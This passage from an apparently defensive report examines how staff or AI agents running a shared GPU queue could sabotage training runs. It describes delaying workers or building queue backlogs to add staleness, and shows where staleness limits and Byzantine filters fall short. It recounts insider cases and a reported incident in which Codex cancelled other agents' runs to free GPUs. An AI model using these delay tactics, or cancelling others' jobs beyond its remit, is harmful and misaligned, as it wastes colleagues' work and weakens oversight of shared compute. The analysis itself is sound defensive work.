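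Waiting for every worker wastes a lot of time in the largest runs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to recover from each one, leaving only 44 per cent of the time for training. Their alternative divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue without it, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

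This design avoids stale gradients because a returning group copies the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. The amount of data in each step still varies, because a missing group contributes nothing. In tests with 256 GPUs, this caused some fluctuation during training but had no significant effect on the final model.

Those tests simulated recovery from failures, and a saboteur might behave differently. Each group trains on its own part of the data, so a saboteur who kept interrupting the same group could reduce the influence of that part, unless the system gave the missed examples to another group. Salpekar and colleagues do not report testing this.

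### Answers waiting in a queue

Asynchronous training is now common in reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some answers take far longer to write than others. In a synchronous system, many GPUs sit idle until the last answer is finished.

In an asynchronous system, writing answers and training overlap. Some machines, called generators, keep writing answers and put the finished ones in a queue. Others, called trainers, take a batch from the queue whenever they are ready and use it to update the model. The generators receive new weights from time to time. An answer's staleness is the number of updates between the version of the model that wrote it and the version that learns from it.

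*Seer* (2025), a paper on speeding up synchronous training, noted that many practitioners still preferred this method in late 2025 because it gave the best and most stable results. By September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek was using asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to its model report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

The main attack in *Game of Threads* has no direct equivalent here. Generators only send answers, while the trainers compute the gradients and hold the learning rate, so a paused generator cannot come back with an oversized update. It can only deliver old answers, though its absence can also change the mix of answers the model learns from.

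An old answer is a less reliable guide because the current model might not have written it. Training software commonly corrects for this by weighting each word by the ratio of its probability under the current version to its probability under the old one. If the old version gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the current version gives it 0.3, the word counts 1.5 times as much. Very large or small ratios make training unstable, so most methods limit them.

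### Staleness limits and their measured effects

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, describe an asynchronous system with an adjustable limit on staleness. They usually set the limit at 8 updates for mathematics and 4 for programming. The system enforces it by refusing to start new answers when too many are already under way or waiting. If $N$ is the number of answers requested so far, $B$ the number in each batch, $i$ the number of updates made and $s$ the limit, then the system requires

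$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + s$$

With batches of 512, ten completed updates and a limit of 4, the generators can have started at most 7,680 answers. The trainers have used 5,120 of these, so at most five batches can be in progress or in the queue. The trainers take the oldest answers first.

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different limits and compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a corrected form of it. Ordinary PPO restricts how far an update can move the model from the version that generated the answers, which holds the model back if that version is old. The corrected method measures the movement from a recent version instead. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

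| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The model scored 29.3 per cent before this training, so ordinary PPO with a limit of 4 made it worse. The score was higher with a limit of 8, which suggests that chance had a large effect on individual runs. The corrected method lost at most one point with limits up to 8, and about five points with no limit. In a separate comparison, asynchronous training reached about the same score in 14.8 hours as synchronous training did in 41.

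Staleness can also vary within one answer. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends new weights to the generators while they are still writing, so the end of a long answer comes from a newer model than the beginning. The maximum staleness is roughly the time the longest answer takes divided by the time between updates. If an answer takes 12 minutes and the trainers update every two minutes, its first words are six updates old by the end. A 30-minute pause in the middle would make them 21 updates old.

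PipelineRL learned about twice as fast on 128 GPUs as the conventional method, in which the model writes a large set of answers and is then updated several times from that set. With PipelineRL, some words were about 50 updates old when the model learned from them, but whole answers stayed close to what the current model would have written. The conventional method worked equally well with 8 or 16 updates per set, but it became slower and less stable with 32, and training failed with 64.

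The learning rate affects how much staleness a run can tolerate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models without correcting for staleness, using GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between deliveries of new weights. A run that is only just stable with new weights every 16 updates would need about half the learning rate to remain stable with new weights every 32.

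Among the unstable runs, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time before performance collapsed. A run can therefore keep improving for a long time after somebody has made it unstable. But Song and colleagues kept the interval fixed throughout each run, so their results do not show what one long pause would do.

### How a scheduling decision could add staleness

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the staleness that builds up while a model writes an answer from what builds up while the answer waits. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an answer and version 12 writes the second half. The answer then waits in the queue until the model reaches version 17. Its average staleness is 6 versions, of which 1 comes from writing and 5 from waiting.

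In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, synchronous training averaged 41.07 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, while asynchronous training without filtering averaged 36.34 per cent. The researchers added a filter called PACE, which discards some answers when the queue grows too long and gives more weight to waiting time than to writing time. This raised the asynchronous average to 41.29 per cent. Each update took 28 seconds, compared with 97 for synchronous training.

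The gap was wider when the model could run programs while solving a problem. Synchronous training scored 45.06 per cent, unfiltered asynchronous training 29.24 and PACE 47.91. These comparisons are the best evidence here that a long queue can make a model worse, although PACE changes both which answers the model trains on and how old they are.

A scheduler could lengthen the queue without changing any answers. Suppose the generators produce one batch a minute and the trainers use one a minute. If somebody pauses the trainers for an hour while the generators continue, 60 batches will pile up. If the trainers then resume and take the oldest batches first, new answers will wait for about 60 updates. The pause makes the training data staler for as long as the backlog lasts, whereas it would only have delayed a synchronous run.

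A queue operator could do this only if the trainers and generators were separate jobs and nothing limited the backlog. The rule Fu and colleagues use would stop the generators after a few batches. DeepSeek's system alternates between generating and training on the same GPUs, so taking those GPUs away stops both.

The number of machines matters too. Piché and colleagues calculate that doubling the GPUs in their system, with everything else unchanged, would double the staleness of the earliest words in an answer. An operator could therefore affect a run's training by giving it extra machines, if the software automatically uses them, even though the change would look helpful.

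### Whether quick answers crowd out slow ones

Short answers finish first, so a trainer that takes whatever is ready will receive too many of them at the start. Suppose 100 answers are always in progress, and half of all problems take one minute while the other half take ten. In the first nine minutes, about 100 answers finish, all of them short. The first long answers arrive in the tenth minute. Over a longer period, the finished answers are half short and half long, because every answer that starts eventually finishes.

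Developers have seen this bias in real systems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that short answers dominate the first batches and the company sometimes discards early short answers so the model doesn't adapt too closely to them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model could learn a false connection between an answer's length and its score. Its developers generate several batches' worth of answers before the first update so that long answers have time to finish. Neither report measures how much the bias would change a finished model.

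The long answers may be especially valuable. *DORA* (2026), a paper on another asynchronous system, reports that the longest 1 per cent of answers are more than ten times the median length and contain rich learning signals. Losing them could plausibly make a model worse at hard problems, but that is an inference.

There is some evidence that discarding old answers favours easy problems. Li, Ling and colleagues found that problems the model did badly on tended to have staler answers. When they discarded answers strictly by age, the model earned higher rewards in training than with the synchronous method but scored lower on the benchmarks, at 39.20 per cent. They suggest that the training problems had become easier on average. Even so, discarding by age worked better than not filtering.

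The bias can be small in practice. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on a model for machine learning engineering, notes that asynchronous training could run fast or immediately failing tasks too often. In two representative runs, however, each task's number of training steps stayed within two of the median.

DeepSeek's engineers also found that the timing of new work affected training. When they started new problems a full batch at a time, their training measurements swung severely. Starting a new problem only after all the answers to an earlier one had finished caused stalls. They now start a new problem whenever enough answers have finished, regardless of which problems those answers belong to.

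Preemption could prolong the bias towards short answers. If a system throws away unfinished answers whenever it stops, every restart repeats the start-up period. In the example above, stopping the run every nine minutes would prevent the model from ever learning from a long answer. Real tasks can take much longer than ten minutes, so less frequent interruptions could have a similar effect. DeepSeek avoids this by saving unfinished answers word by word and continuing them after the interruption.

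### Defences and their limits

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend making all workers wait for one another at intervals, such as after every pass through the data. If an attacker pauses a worker in pass 100, the whole run is then held up at the end of that pass, so the worker cannot apply its old learning rate in pass 350. These waits do not stop the attack that uses many stale gradients, because it needs only short pauses. They also bring back some of the waiting that asynchronous training avoids.

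Keeping the learning rate on a central server prevents oversized updates more directly, because pausing the server pauses the whole run. Some systems split the load across several servers. If each has its own copy of the rate, somebody could pause one while the others continue, and oversized updates may return. A central rate also does not prevent stale gradients.

One defense against stale gradients is to discard a worker's calculation and restart it if the other workers have made more than a set number of updates since it began. If the limit is 50 and 100 workers try to apply gradients from the same old weights, only about the first half of those gradients are applied. This method doesn't protect against an old learning rate, because the worker keeps that rate when it restarts.

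In reinforcement learning, both *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describe ignoring only the parts of an answer that are too old, which saves the newer parts of long answers. A staleness limit may also be looser than its name suggests. Li, Ling and colleagues explain that their setting of 8 limited the amount of unfinished work but did not strictly cap the age of every answer. An answer on a paused generator could exceed that limit.

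Filters for faulty workers try to detect bad updates from their content. Kardam, a filter from 2018, checks whether a worker's gradients change unusually fast as the weights change, and reduces the influence of stale gradients. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than about a third of the workers are faulty. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that someone who controls the operating system can interfere with more workers than such a filter can tolerate, even all of them. The workers also run the correct program on genuine data, so their gradients may look normal.

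Zeno++, a later filter, does not need most workers to be reliable. The server keeps a small trusted dataset and accepts an update only if it seems likely to reduce the loss on that data. This should catch many oversized updates if the server checks the step at its full size. It is less certain to catch a slight bias towards one class. Anyone who can pause the server can also delay the checks.

Mathematical guarantees have a similar weakness. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that one training method converges when answers arrive after random delays, and includes experiments in which longer answers are staler. But a saboteur could repeatedly delay answers from the same dataset, and a staleness filter would then discard much of that dataset without any sign of a fault. A team can check for this by counting how many answers from each dataset the system trains on and how many it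 discards, much as the *Frontis-MA1* developers counted training steps for each task.

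## Recorded cases of insiders and AI agents misusing training compute

In the best-known case of sabotage inside an AI company, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 for interfering with model training. He had more access than a queue operator has, but his grievance was reportedly about computing, and ByteDance said he was unhappy with how his team divided its resources.

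### The ByteDance intern

Tian was a graduate student at Peking University who had worked on ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes him as the longest-serving intern in his group. By 2024 he was leading a text-to-image project that used more than 1,000 GPUs. He shared storage and a training cluster with colleagues and could log in to at least one machine that other people were responsible for.

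There are three accounts of what Tian did. ByteDance gave its account in a notice to all staff in November 2024. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article from the news portal iFeng (凤凰网), quotes the notice. Tian gave his account in a podcast in October 2026, after investors had valued his new company at $200 million. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him.

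| | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| Target | A team research project | An image project on fewer than 100 GPUs, then a large video project called Goku | One other intern's jobs |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Altering shared software and files so that the failures looked like chance faults | Stopping or hanging jobs about five times, with a program that ChatGPT wrote |

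凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three colleagues who signed the statement and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but they are still one side of a dispute. Tian had not publicly answered their technical claims by mid-October.

The extent of the damage is also disputed. According to the statement, Goku's training runs at first broke down every day or two, and later every two or three hours. If such a run saved its progress hourly and took 15 minutes to restart, it would lose more than a quarter of its time. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the fault. ByteDance, however, said the interference affected a research project but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).

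Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and over $10 million. ByteDance called these figures severely exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The $10 million figure still spread, and the headline of Rogelberg's Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), stated it as fact.

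In November 2024 ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still undecided in October 2026. Tian accepts the award and says it equals his three years of pay as an intern plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the award is a poor measure of the damage he did.

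虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on the colleagues' statement, reports that an engineer discovered the sabotage on the morning of 30 July while examining a machine that kept failing. Somebody had altered its copy of PyTorch, the standard software library for training models, in the part that divides the training examples among machines. The login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in. Tian told his manager that he had logged in to study the code. The next day a colleague found a collection of scripts for disrupting training in Tian's personal folder.

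The alteration removed the fixed random seed, so the machines no longer divided the examples consistently. The model trained on some dozens of times and missed many others. A tamper-proof log of the data order would have exposed this within a few batches. Without one, the engineers spent more than two months suspecting the network, the hardware and their own settings. The colleagues say that Tian attended the daily meetings about the failures and changed his code to evade the checks the engineers planned next.

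### How far the case applies to a queue

Resource allocation explains only part of the colleagues' timeline. They say that Tian's project and Goku began with roughly equal numbers of GPUs, and that managers favoured Goku after a competitor released a video model in June. That fits the dates in ByteDance's notice. But the colleagues say the first sabotage happened in March, against a small project, before there was much competition for machines.

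Tian denies that he was short of GPUs and says he acted because the other intern was bullying quieter members of the group. In a Bloomberg interview relayed by 凤凰网, he also said that he had shut down the intern's programs to free up computing power for other researchers, and called this a "vigilante act". Stopping a job frees its GPUs, but a job that has been made to hang keeps its machines while doing nothing.

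A queue operator could not have done most of what the colleagues allege, because altering software on a training machine requires permission to change files there, which an operator normally lacks. The case is better evidence about motive. It suggests that someone with a promising career may sabotage colleagues over a dispute about computing or over how they treat one another.

Tian's own version is closer to what an operator can do, because Slurm lets operators stop anyone's job. His accusation against the other intern is closer still. He said that the intern had administrator rights, occupied GPUs meant for colleagues and then began stopping their jobs, and that complaints to the group's leader achieved nothing. He also said that one evening a colleague had not submitted any jobs because he expected the intern to stop them. Nobody has confirmed this, and Tian has an obvious interest in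 the story. If it is true, no scheduler's records would show all the harm, because the colleague's experiments never entered the queue.

The colleagues' statement also alleges that the image model Tian let them test every day was PixArt, a publicly available model, and that the model he was actually training performed badly. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网 published its report. False results like these could persuade managers to keep giving a project GPUs, even if no one tampers with the scheduler.

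### Staff who used the machines for themselves

An engineer in Beijing did much more measurable damage while trying to make room for private work. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), reprinted from a newspaper for Chinese prosecutors, names him only as Wang and says he worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In the summer of 2024 the company moved his department to a new cluster and told its staff they would no longer be allowed to use the old one, but Wang's password still worked there.

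On 3 September Wang logged in to the old cluster, opened a folder belonging to the AI games department, started a command to delete everything in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and removed 89 terabytes of models and training data. Operations staff eventually noticed a problem, traced the command to his computer and stopped it. The department halted all development for almost 20 days while it recovered most of the data.

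Wang said he had thought the cluster was abandoned, but prosecutors did not believe him because of messages on his phone. He had agreed to train models for an acquaintance on the company's machines, and he knew of someone who had lost a job for doing the same. Prosecutors concluded that he deleted the data to make space for a model he needed for this private work. He received a prison sentence of five years and ten months, and a court rejected his appeal in June 2026.

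The court also ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, which covered more than 160,000 in wages and more than 40,000 in computing used for the recovery. Prosecutors had to argue that computing counted as an economic loss. Calculating loss from recovery costs works much better for deletion than for delay, because a delay leaves nothing to restore and so almost no loss to count.

Cryptocurrency mining is a more familiar private use of research computers. Mining programs perform huge numbers of calculations for a chance of earning digital coins, and a miner who uses an employer's machines does not pay for the hardware or electricity. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes an authorised user who mined Bitcoin at two NSF-funded supercomputing centres with computing time meant for research projects. One weekend, staff at one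 centre noticed odd behaviour in his account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection because they thought somebody might have stolen the account. When they contacted the user, he said he had started the programs himself.

The researcher used more than $150,000 of computing to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000, according to the inspector general's report to Congress, as quoted by Fox News. He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any. The universities also said he may have tried to hide what he was doing.

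A contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had access to its servers and supercomputers for data archiving and software support. He began work in January 2018 and was soon using them to mine the cryptocurrencies Ethereum and Monero. CSIRO detected a serious impairment of its systems and reported it immediately, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers*. He made A$9,400 from the mining, which used at least A$76,000 of supercomputing time, according to Information Age. He received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community.

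| Case | Value to the insider | Cost of the computing | Cost per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputing centres | $8,000–10,000 | Over $150,000 | At least $15 |
| CSIRO | A$9,400 | At least A$76,000 | At least $8 |

Mining is therefore a wasteful way to profit from a research cluster. A queue operator who moves their own experiments forward gets full use of the machines, and the experiments look like the cluster's normal work. Neither an overseas connection nor an overloaded server would expose that operator. The mining cases show that people with ordinary access do take computing for themselves, but the cases probably over-represent people who did it clumsily.

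### Agents that run training jobs

Software agents already help look after training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, reports that the company's agents have a 79 per cent success rate at monitoring runs. It also estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

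An agent can fail at monitoring a run without harming anyone else's work. If it misses a crash, for example, only that run loses time. The risk to other people's work depends more on what the agent can do when it decides something is wrong. Whoever monitors a run often has to restart or cancel it, so they usually have permission to stop at least some work on the cluster.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Tanishq Mathew Abraham reported on social media that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had cancelled two other agents' runs on a shared cluster because they were taking up GPUs. This is one person's account, and it does not include logs, the agent's instructions, how much work the runs lost, or whether a person or another program first noticed the cancellations.

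The Codex agent may not have needed special permission. If one researcher starts three agents under a single user account, each can cancel the others' jobs, and the scheduler treats every cancellation as the researcher's own. If the agents had separate accounts, the Codex agent must have had permission to cancel other users' jobs. Abraham's report alone does not show which setup was used, and the two call for different remedies.

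If the report is accurate, the agent used a power that every queue operator has, so the incident is closer to queue abuse than the code changes at ByteDance were. The agent need not have been hostile, since an agent told to finish an experiment may treat other jobs as obstacles unless it is also told that they matter. The case fits Pistillo and colleagues' argument for treating AI agents as insiders.

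Rare mistakes can become routine when many agents are making decisions. Suppose an organisation's agents make 2,000 decisions a day about whether to start, stop or restart jobs, and one decision in 10,000 wrongly stops somebody else's work. This would happen about once every five days. A human administrator with the same error rate who made 20 such decisions a day would do it about once every 500 days.

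### Why queue sabotage could stay out of the public record

None of the people or agents in these cases delayed a project by changing its queue priority alone. The nearest examples are Tian's account of stopping jobs, his accusation against the other intern, and the Codex report. All three involve stopped jobs, which are easier to notice than delayed ones because the owner can see that they have ended.

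The four human cases were discovered because something was technically wrong. An engineer found altered code, operations staff noticed a fault, and the two research organisations detected strange activity or overloaded machines. A change of priority need not cause a fault and can pass for ordinary management. A suspicious manager would have to show why the operator made the change. Wang's case suggests this can be hard, because prosecutors had evidence of 89 terabytes of deleted data and still needed private messages to establish his motive.

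Companies also have little reason to publish such incidents. The South China Morning Post reports that ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and commented publicly in October, after rumours had spread on social media. Most of the technical detail came two years later from former colleagues who were angry about a podcast. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that companies in China rarely sue interns or seek so much from them. The other human cases became public through prosecutors, police or an inspector general. A company that suspected a queue operator of favouritism could remove the operator's permission without anyone outside hearing of it.

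Finding no public case of queue sabotage would be only weak evidence that it had never happened. If it had happened 20 times, and each incident had a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If it had never happened, that chance would be 100 per cent, so an empty record would favour "never" over "20 times" by only 1.5 to 1. With 100 incidents, the chance of an empty record would fall to 13 per cent, which makes an empty record better evidence against frequent sabotage than against occasional sabotage. The 2 per cent is a guess, and a lower figure would make the evidence even weaker.

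Queue-only sabotage may also be uncommon. Many people who resent a colleague's project can damage it more directly, because they train models on the same machines and can change files there. An operator who wants compute for their own work may only need to ask for it, or to move a job up the queue occasionally. Delaying someone else's project for weeks takes repeated attention, and each change adds to any log the site keeps.

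## Limiting what a queue operator can do alone

By his own account, Tian stopped a colleague's jobs without asking anybody. Wang deleted another department's data from a cluster his own department had already left. Two long-established security principles would have made both acts harder. Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one can complete it alone.

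NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards written for US federal agencies and widely used elsewhere, includes both least privilege and separation of duties. NIST applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which is broad enough to include AI agents. For separation of duties, it asks organisations to write down which duties to keep apart and set permissions to match. NIST's stated aim for this separation is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so two people who cooperate may still get round it.

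### Dividing up control of the queue

Running a shared queue involves four duties that different people can hold.

| Duty | Who could hold it | What they should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the allocation policy | Research managers | Change individual jobs |
| Apply the policy | Queue operators | Change teams' shares or approve exceptions |
| Grant exceptions | Researchers from several teams, in turn | Approve requests from their own team, or make the change themselves |
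| Review exceptions and permissions | Security or audit staff | Change the queue or edit its logs |

The last row follows NIST's advice that people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. A university group of ten cannot spare four people for these duties, and the student who runs its cluster is probably competing with the other members for GPUs. The group can still require someone else to approve before that student moves their own jobs up the queue.

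NIST also recommends that people with special permissions use an ordinary account for ordinary work. An operator's own experiments then go through the queue on the same terms as everyone else's. Regular reviews of permissions matter too, because people change jobs and keep their old access. A review when Wang's department changed clusters could have removed his access to the old cluster.

### Permission levels in Slurm

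The three levels of special permission that SchedMD defines differ in their power over accounts and settings as well as jobs.

| Level | Power over jobs | Power over accounts and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Account coordinator | Can hold, cancel, requeue or reassign jobs within their own account | Can add users and sub-accounts and change limits, but cannot raise job limits above those of the parent account |
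| Operator | Can change any job | Can change any user or account, appoint other operators and manage reservations |
| Administrator | Can change any job | Has an operator's powers, and can alter anything on the central controller |

Slurm's operator level grants more power than most operators need. Someone whose task is to rescue stuck jobs can also change every team's share and appoint more operators. Slurm has no level between coordinator and operator, so a site cannot use these levels to let a person reorder jobs across teams without also granting the other powers.

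Many support tasks need only the coordinator level. In the SchedMD support ticket *limit admin and operator roles to specific accounts* (2018), a customer asked how the head of a research group could hold, release and cancel the group's jobs but nobody else's, and SchedMD recommended making that person a coordinator. The site has to grant the role explicitly, because belonging to an account does not give a user power over its other members. *SLURM Operator Role (to cancel SLURM Jobs)* (Buckley, 2018) describes a user in an account called "jobadmin" who could not cancel another member's job.

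A coordinator can still favour one project over another within their own account. If the projects have separate sub-accounts, the coordinator could reassign one project's jobs to the other's sub-account. The second project would then be charged for the first one's computing and lose fair-share priority.

For changes that affect several teams, a site can give a small program, rather than staff, access to the operator account. Staff send the program a request, and it checks that the request has been approved, makes the change and writes a log that staff cannot edit. Operators then do their daily work without holding operator rights. Somebody still has to maintain the program, and changes to its code need a second person's approval for the same reason that changes to the queue do.

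### Priority classes and quotas in Kubernetes

The administrator of a Kubernetes cluster defines priority classes, each with a name and a priority number of up to one billion, and users request a class by name when they create a pod. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that an untrusted user could create pods at the highest priorities and cause other people's pods to be evicted. Without restrictions, an ordinary user can do some of the same damage as a queue operator.

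An evicted pod has 30 seconds by default to shut down, which may be too short for a large training run to save a checkpoint. Administrators can avoid these evictions by making a priority class non-preempting. Its pods go ahead of lower-priority pods in the queue but wait for machines to become free. This suits an urgent evaluation that can wait a little, because other people's queued jobs may start later but their running jobs don't lose any work.

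Quotas can limit how much a team uses each priority class. Kubernetes applies them to a namespace, a named section of the cluster that usually belongs to one team. An example in its documentation allows at most ten high-priority pods. The documentation lists pods, processors, memory and temporary storage as resources that a priority-class quota can limit, but not GPUs. A site can limit GPUs indirectly by limiting the number of pods. If every training pod uses one machine with eight GPUs, a limit of ten pods allows at most 80 GPUs.

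Such a quota restricts only its own namespace, so a team without one could still use the class freely. Kubernetes has a separate admission setting that blocks a chosen class everywhere except in namespaces with a matching quota. This is a much safer default because a new team can't use the top class until somebody grants it access.

Kueue, the add-on that Runway uses, can divide permissions more finely than Slurm. *Setup RBAC* describes Kueue's role-based access control, which gives people permissions through roles. The standard administrator role covers queues, quotas and workloads (Kueue's records of submitted jobs). A site can also create narrower roles that let one person edit workloads but only view quotas, another edit quotas, and a reviewer view both without changing either.

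Administrators can also write rules that Kubernetes checks before it accepts a change, using the built-in feature described in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*. For example, a site could reject any request for the top priority class unless it includes an approval number and an end time. The rule can check that the number is present, but confirming that somebody issued it would require a call to an outside program. Operators should not be able to edit these rules, or they could remove the restriction before making a change.

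### Ai2's budgets for GPU time

Permissions limit who can make exceptions, but a better allocation policy can reduce the number of exceptions people need. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, described how it had replaced a priority system that had stopped working. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they are requesting two to three times that number.

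Under the old system, researchers could choose a job's priority and protect it from preemption, up to a limit for each team. Eventually only high-priority jobs ran. Some researchers left idle jobs on GPUs to have machines ready for debugging. Engineers spent most of their support-ticket time negotiating with the owners of protected jobs running on faulty machines.

Ai2 tried controlling priorities more tightly, then gave important projects their own GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever a project was not ready to use them, while other teams waited. Ai2 now divides GPU time instead of GPUs. Managers give each programme a percentage, which the programme's managers divide among its projects. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026) relays an example in which a programme has 70 per cent of the cluster's GPU time and one of its projects has half of that, which entitles the project to 35 per cent of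 the total.

The scheduler uses these shares to decide which jobs to run. Each job within a team's budget gets a minimum running time, during which other jobs cannot preempt it. Afterwards, the scheduler can give its machines to another job, so that teams take turns on the same machines (time-slicing). Jobs outside the budget can still run, but they have no protection from preemption.

An idle job now uses up part of its owner's team's GPU-hour budget. On a 1,000-GPU cluster, a project with a 35 per cent share is entitled to 252,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Leaving eight GPUs idle for a week would use up 1,344 of them. Under strategy-proof rules, a team gains nothing by misstating a job's needs, whereas a budget deducts all the GPU time the team takes, including idle time.

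In an early 30-day trial, teams received 98 per cent of the GPU time they were due, and the worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90 per cent. Cluster occupancy stayed at 98 per cent. The 90th-percentile wait for debugging jobs fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74 per cent, because jobs now leave a faulty machine automatically once their minimum time is over.

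Ai2 now protects interactive sessions for at most eight hours, which users of those sessions find less convenient. Large jobs can also wait longer because the free GPUs are scattered across machines, a problem Ai2 was still investigating. The trial compared one month with an earlier period, so other changes may have contributed to the fall from two hours to 30 seconds, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

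Budgets should remove most of the need for operators to rank jobs by hand, but they do not determine when a team gets its GPU time. Suppose a safety team has 2 per cent of a 1,000-GPU cluster, or 14,400 GPU-hours a month, and needs to run a test on 256 GPUs for 20 hours before Friday. The test would use 5,120 GPU-hours, which is within the team's budget, but the budget does not guarantee that 256 GPUs will be free in time. Deadlines, faults and very large jobs will still require some exceptions.

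Budgets also shift power to whoever edits them. If somebody cut the programme's share from 70 to 60 per cent, the project's share would fall from 35 to 30 per cent without any change to its jobs. Everyone should therefore be able to see the shares and any changes to them. They should also see how much time each team received, because an overall figure can hide a starved team. If a team with a 2 per cent share received nothing and every other team received its full share, the cluster would still have delivered 98 per cent of the time due.

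Nor can budgets settle a dispute about the budget itself, such as the one over OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### A procedure for overrides

The remaining exceptions need a procedure quick enough that people will use it. The one below is for a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and other sites would choose different numbers.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reason | The request names the job, the machines and hours it needs, the deadline and the consequence of missing it |
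| Second approver | The next person on a rota decides. They cannot belong to the team that benefits or the team that runs the queue. After 30 minutes without an answer, the request goes to the next person |
| Cap | One override can cover up to 128 GPUs for 24 hours. All overrides together can use up to 5 per cent of the cluster's monthly GPU time |
| Expiry | The override ends when the job finishes or at the stated time, whichever comes first |
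| Notice | Owners of displaced jobs receive the reason, the approver's name and the expected delay. Owners of running jobs get at least 15 minutes to save their work |
| Appeal | A displaced owner can appeal to a manager outside the teams involved, who decides within two hours and can end the override |

The monthly cap of 36,864 GPU-hours, or 12 overrides of the maximum size, prevents many small overrides from adding up to a large one. In the earlier queueing example, promoting jobs worth another 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity would raise the low-priority wait from 64 hours to 69.

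In Slurm, a reservation is a safer way to grant an override than a priority set by hand, because a reservation has an end time. The machine time should also count against the benefiting team's own budget, so that the override gives the team its computing time earlier but doesn't increase the total.

The program that applies the override can compare the scheduler's predicted start times before and after the change, and notify the owner of every job that is now expected to start later. These predictions are rough because jobs often finish early, but they are accurate enough for warning someone that a two-day wait has become three.

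### An urgent request

The safety test from the earlier example needs 20 hours of computing before a release meeting at 9 a.m. on Friday. Suppose it runs on 64 GPUs, and its owner learns at 2 p.m. on Wednesday that it will not start until Saturday and asks for an override.

| Time on Wednesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The owner starts filling in the request |
| 14:10 | The program confirms that the request is within the cap and alerts the first approver |
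| 14:40 | The first approver has not answered, so the request goes to a second |
| 14:55 | The second approver agrees, and the program notifies the owners of two training jobs |
| 15:10 | The training jobs have saved their work, and the test starts |

The test finishes at 11:10 on Thursday, almost 22 hours before the meeting. An operator acting alone, who also gave the training jobs 15 minutes to save, could have started it at 14:15, so the procedure added 55 minutes. If the first approver had answered within 15 minutes, the procedure would have added 25 minutes.

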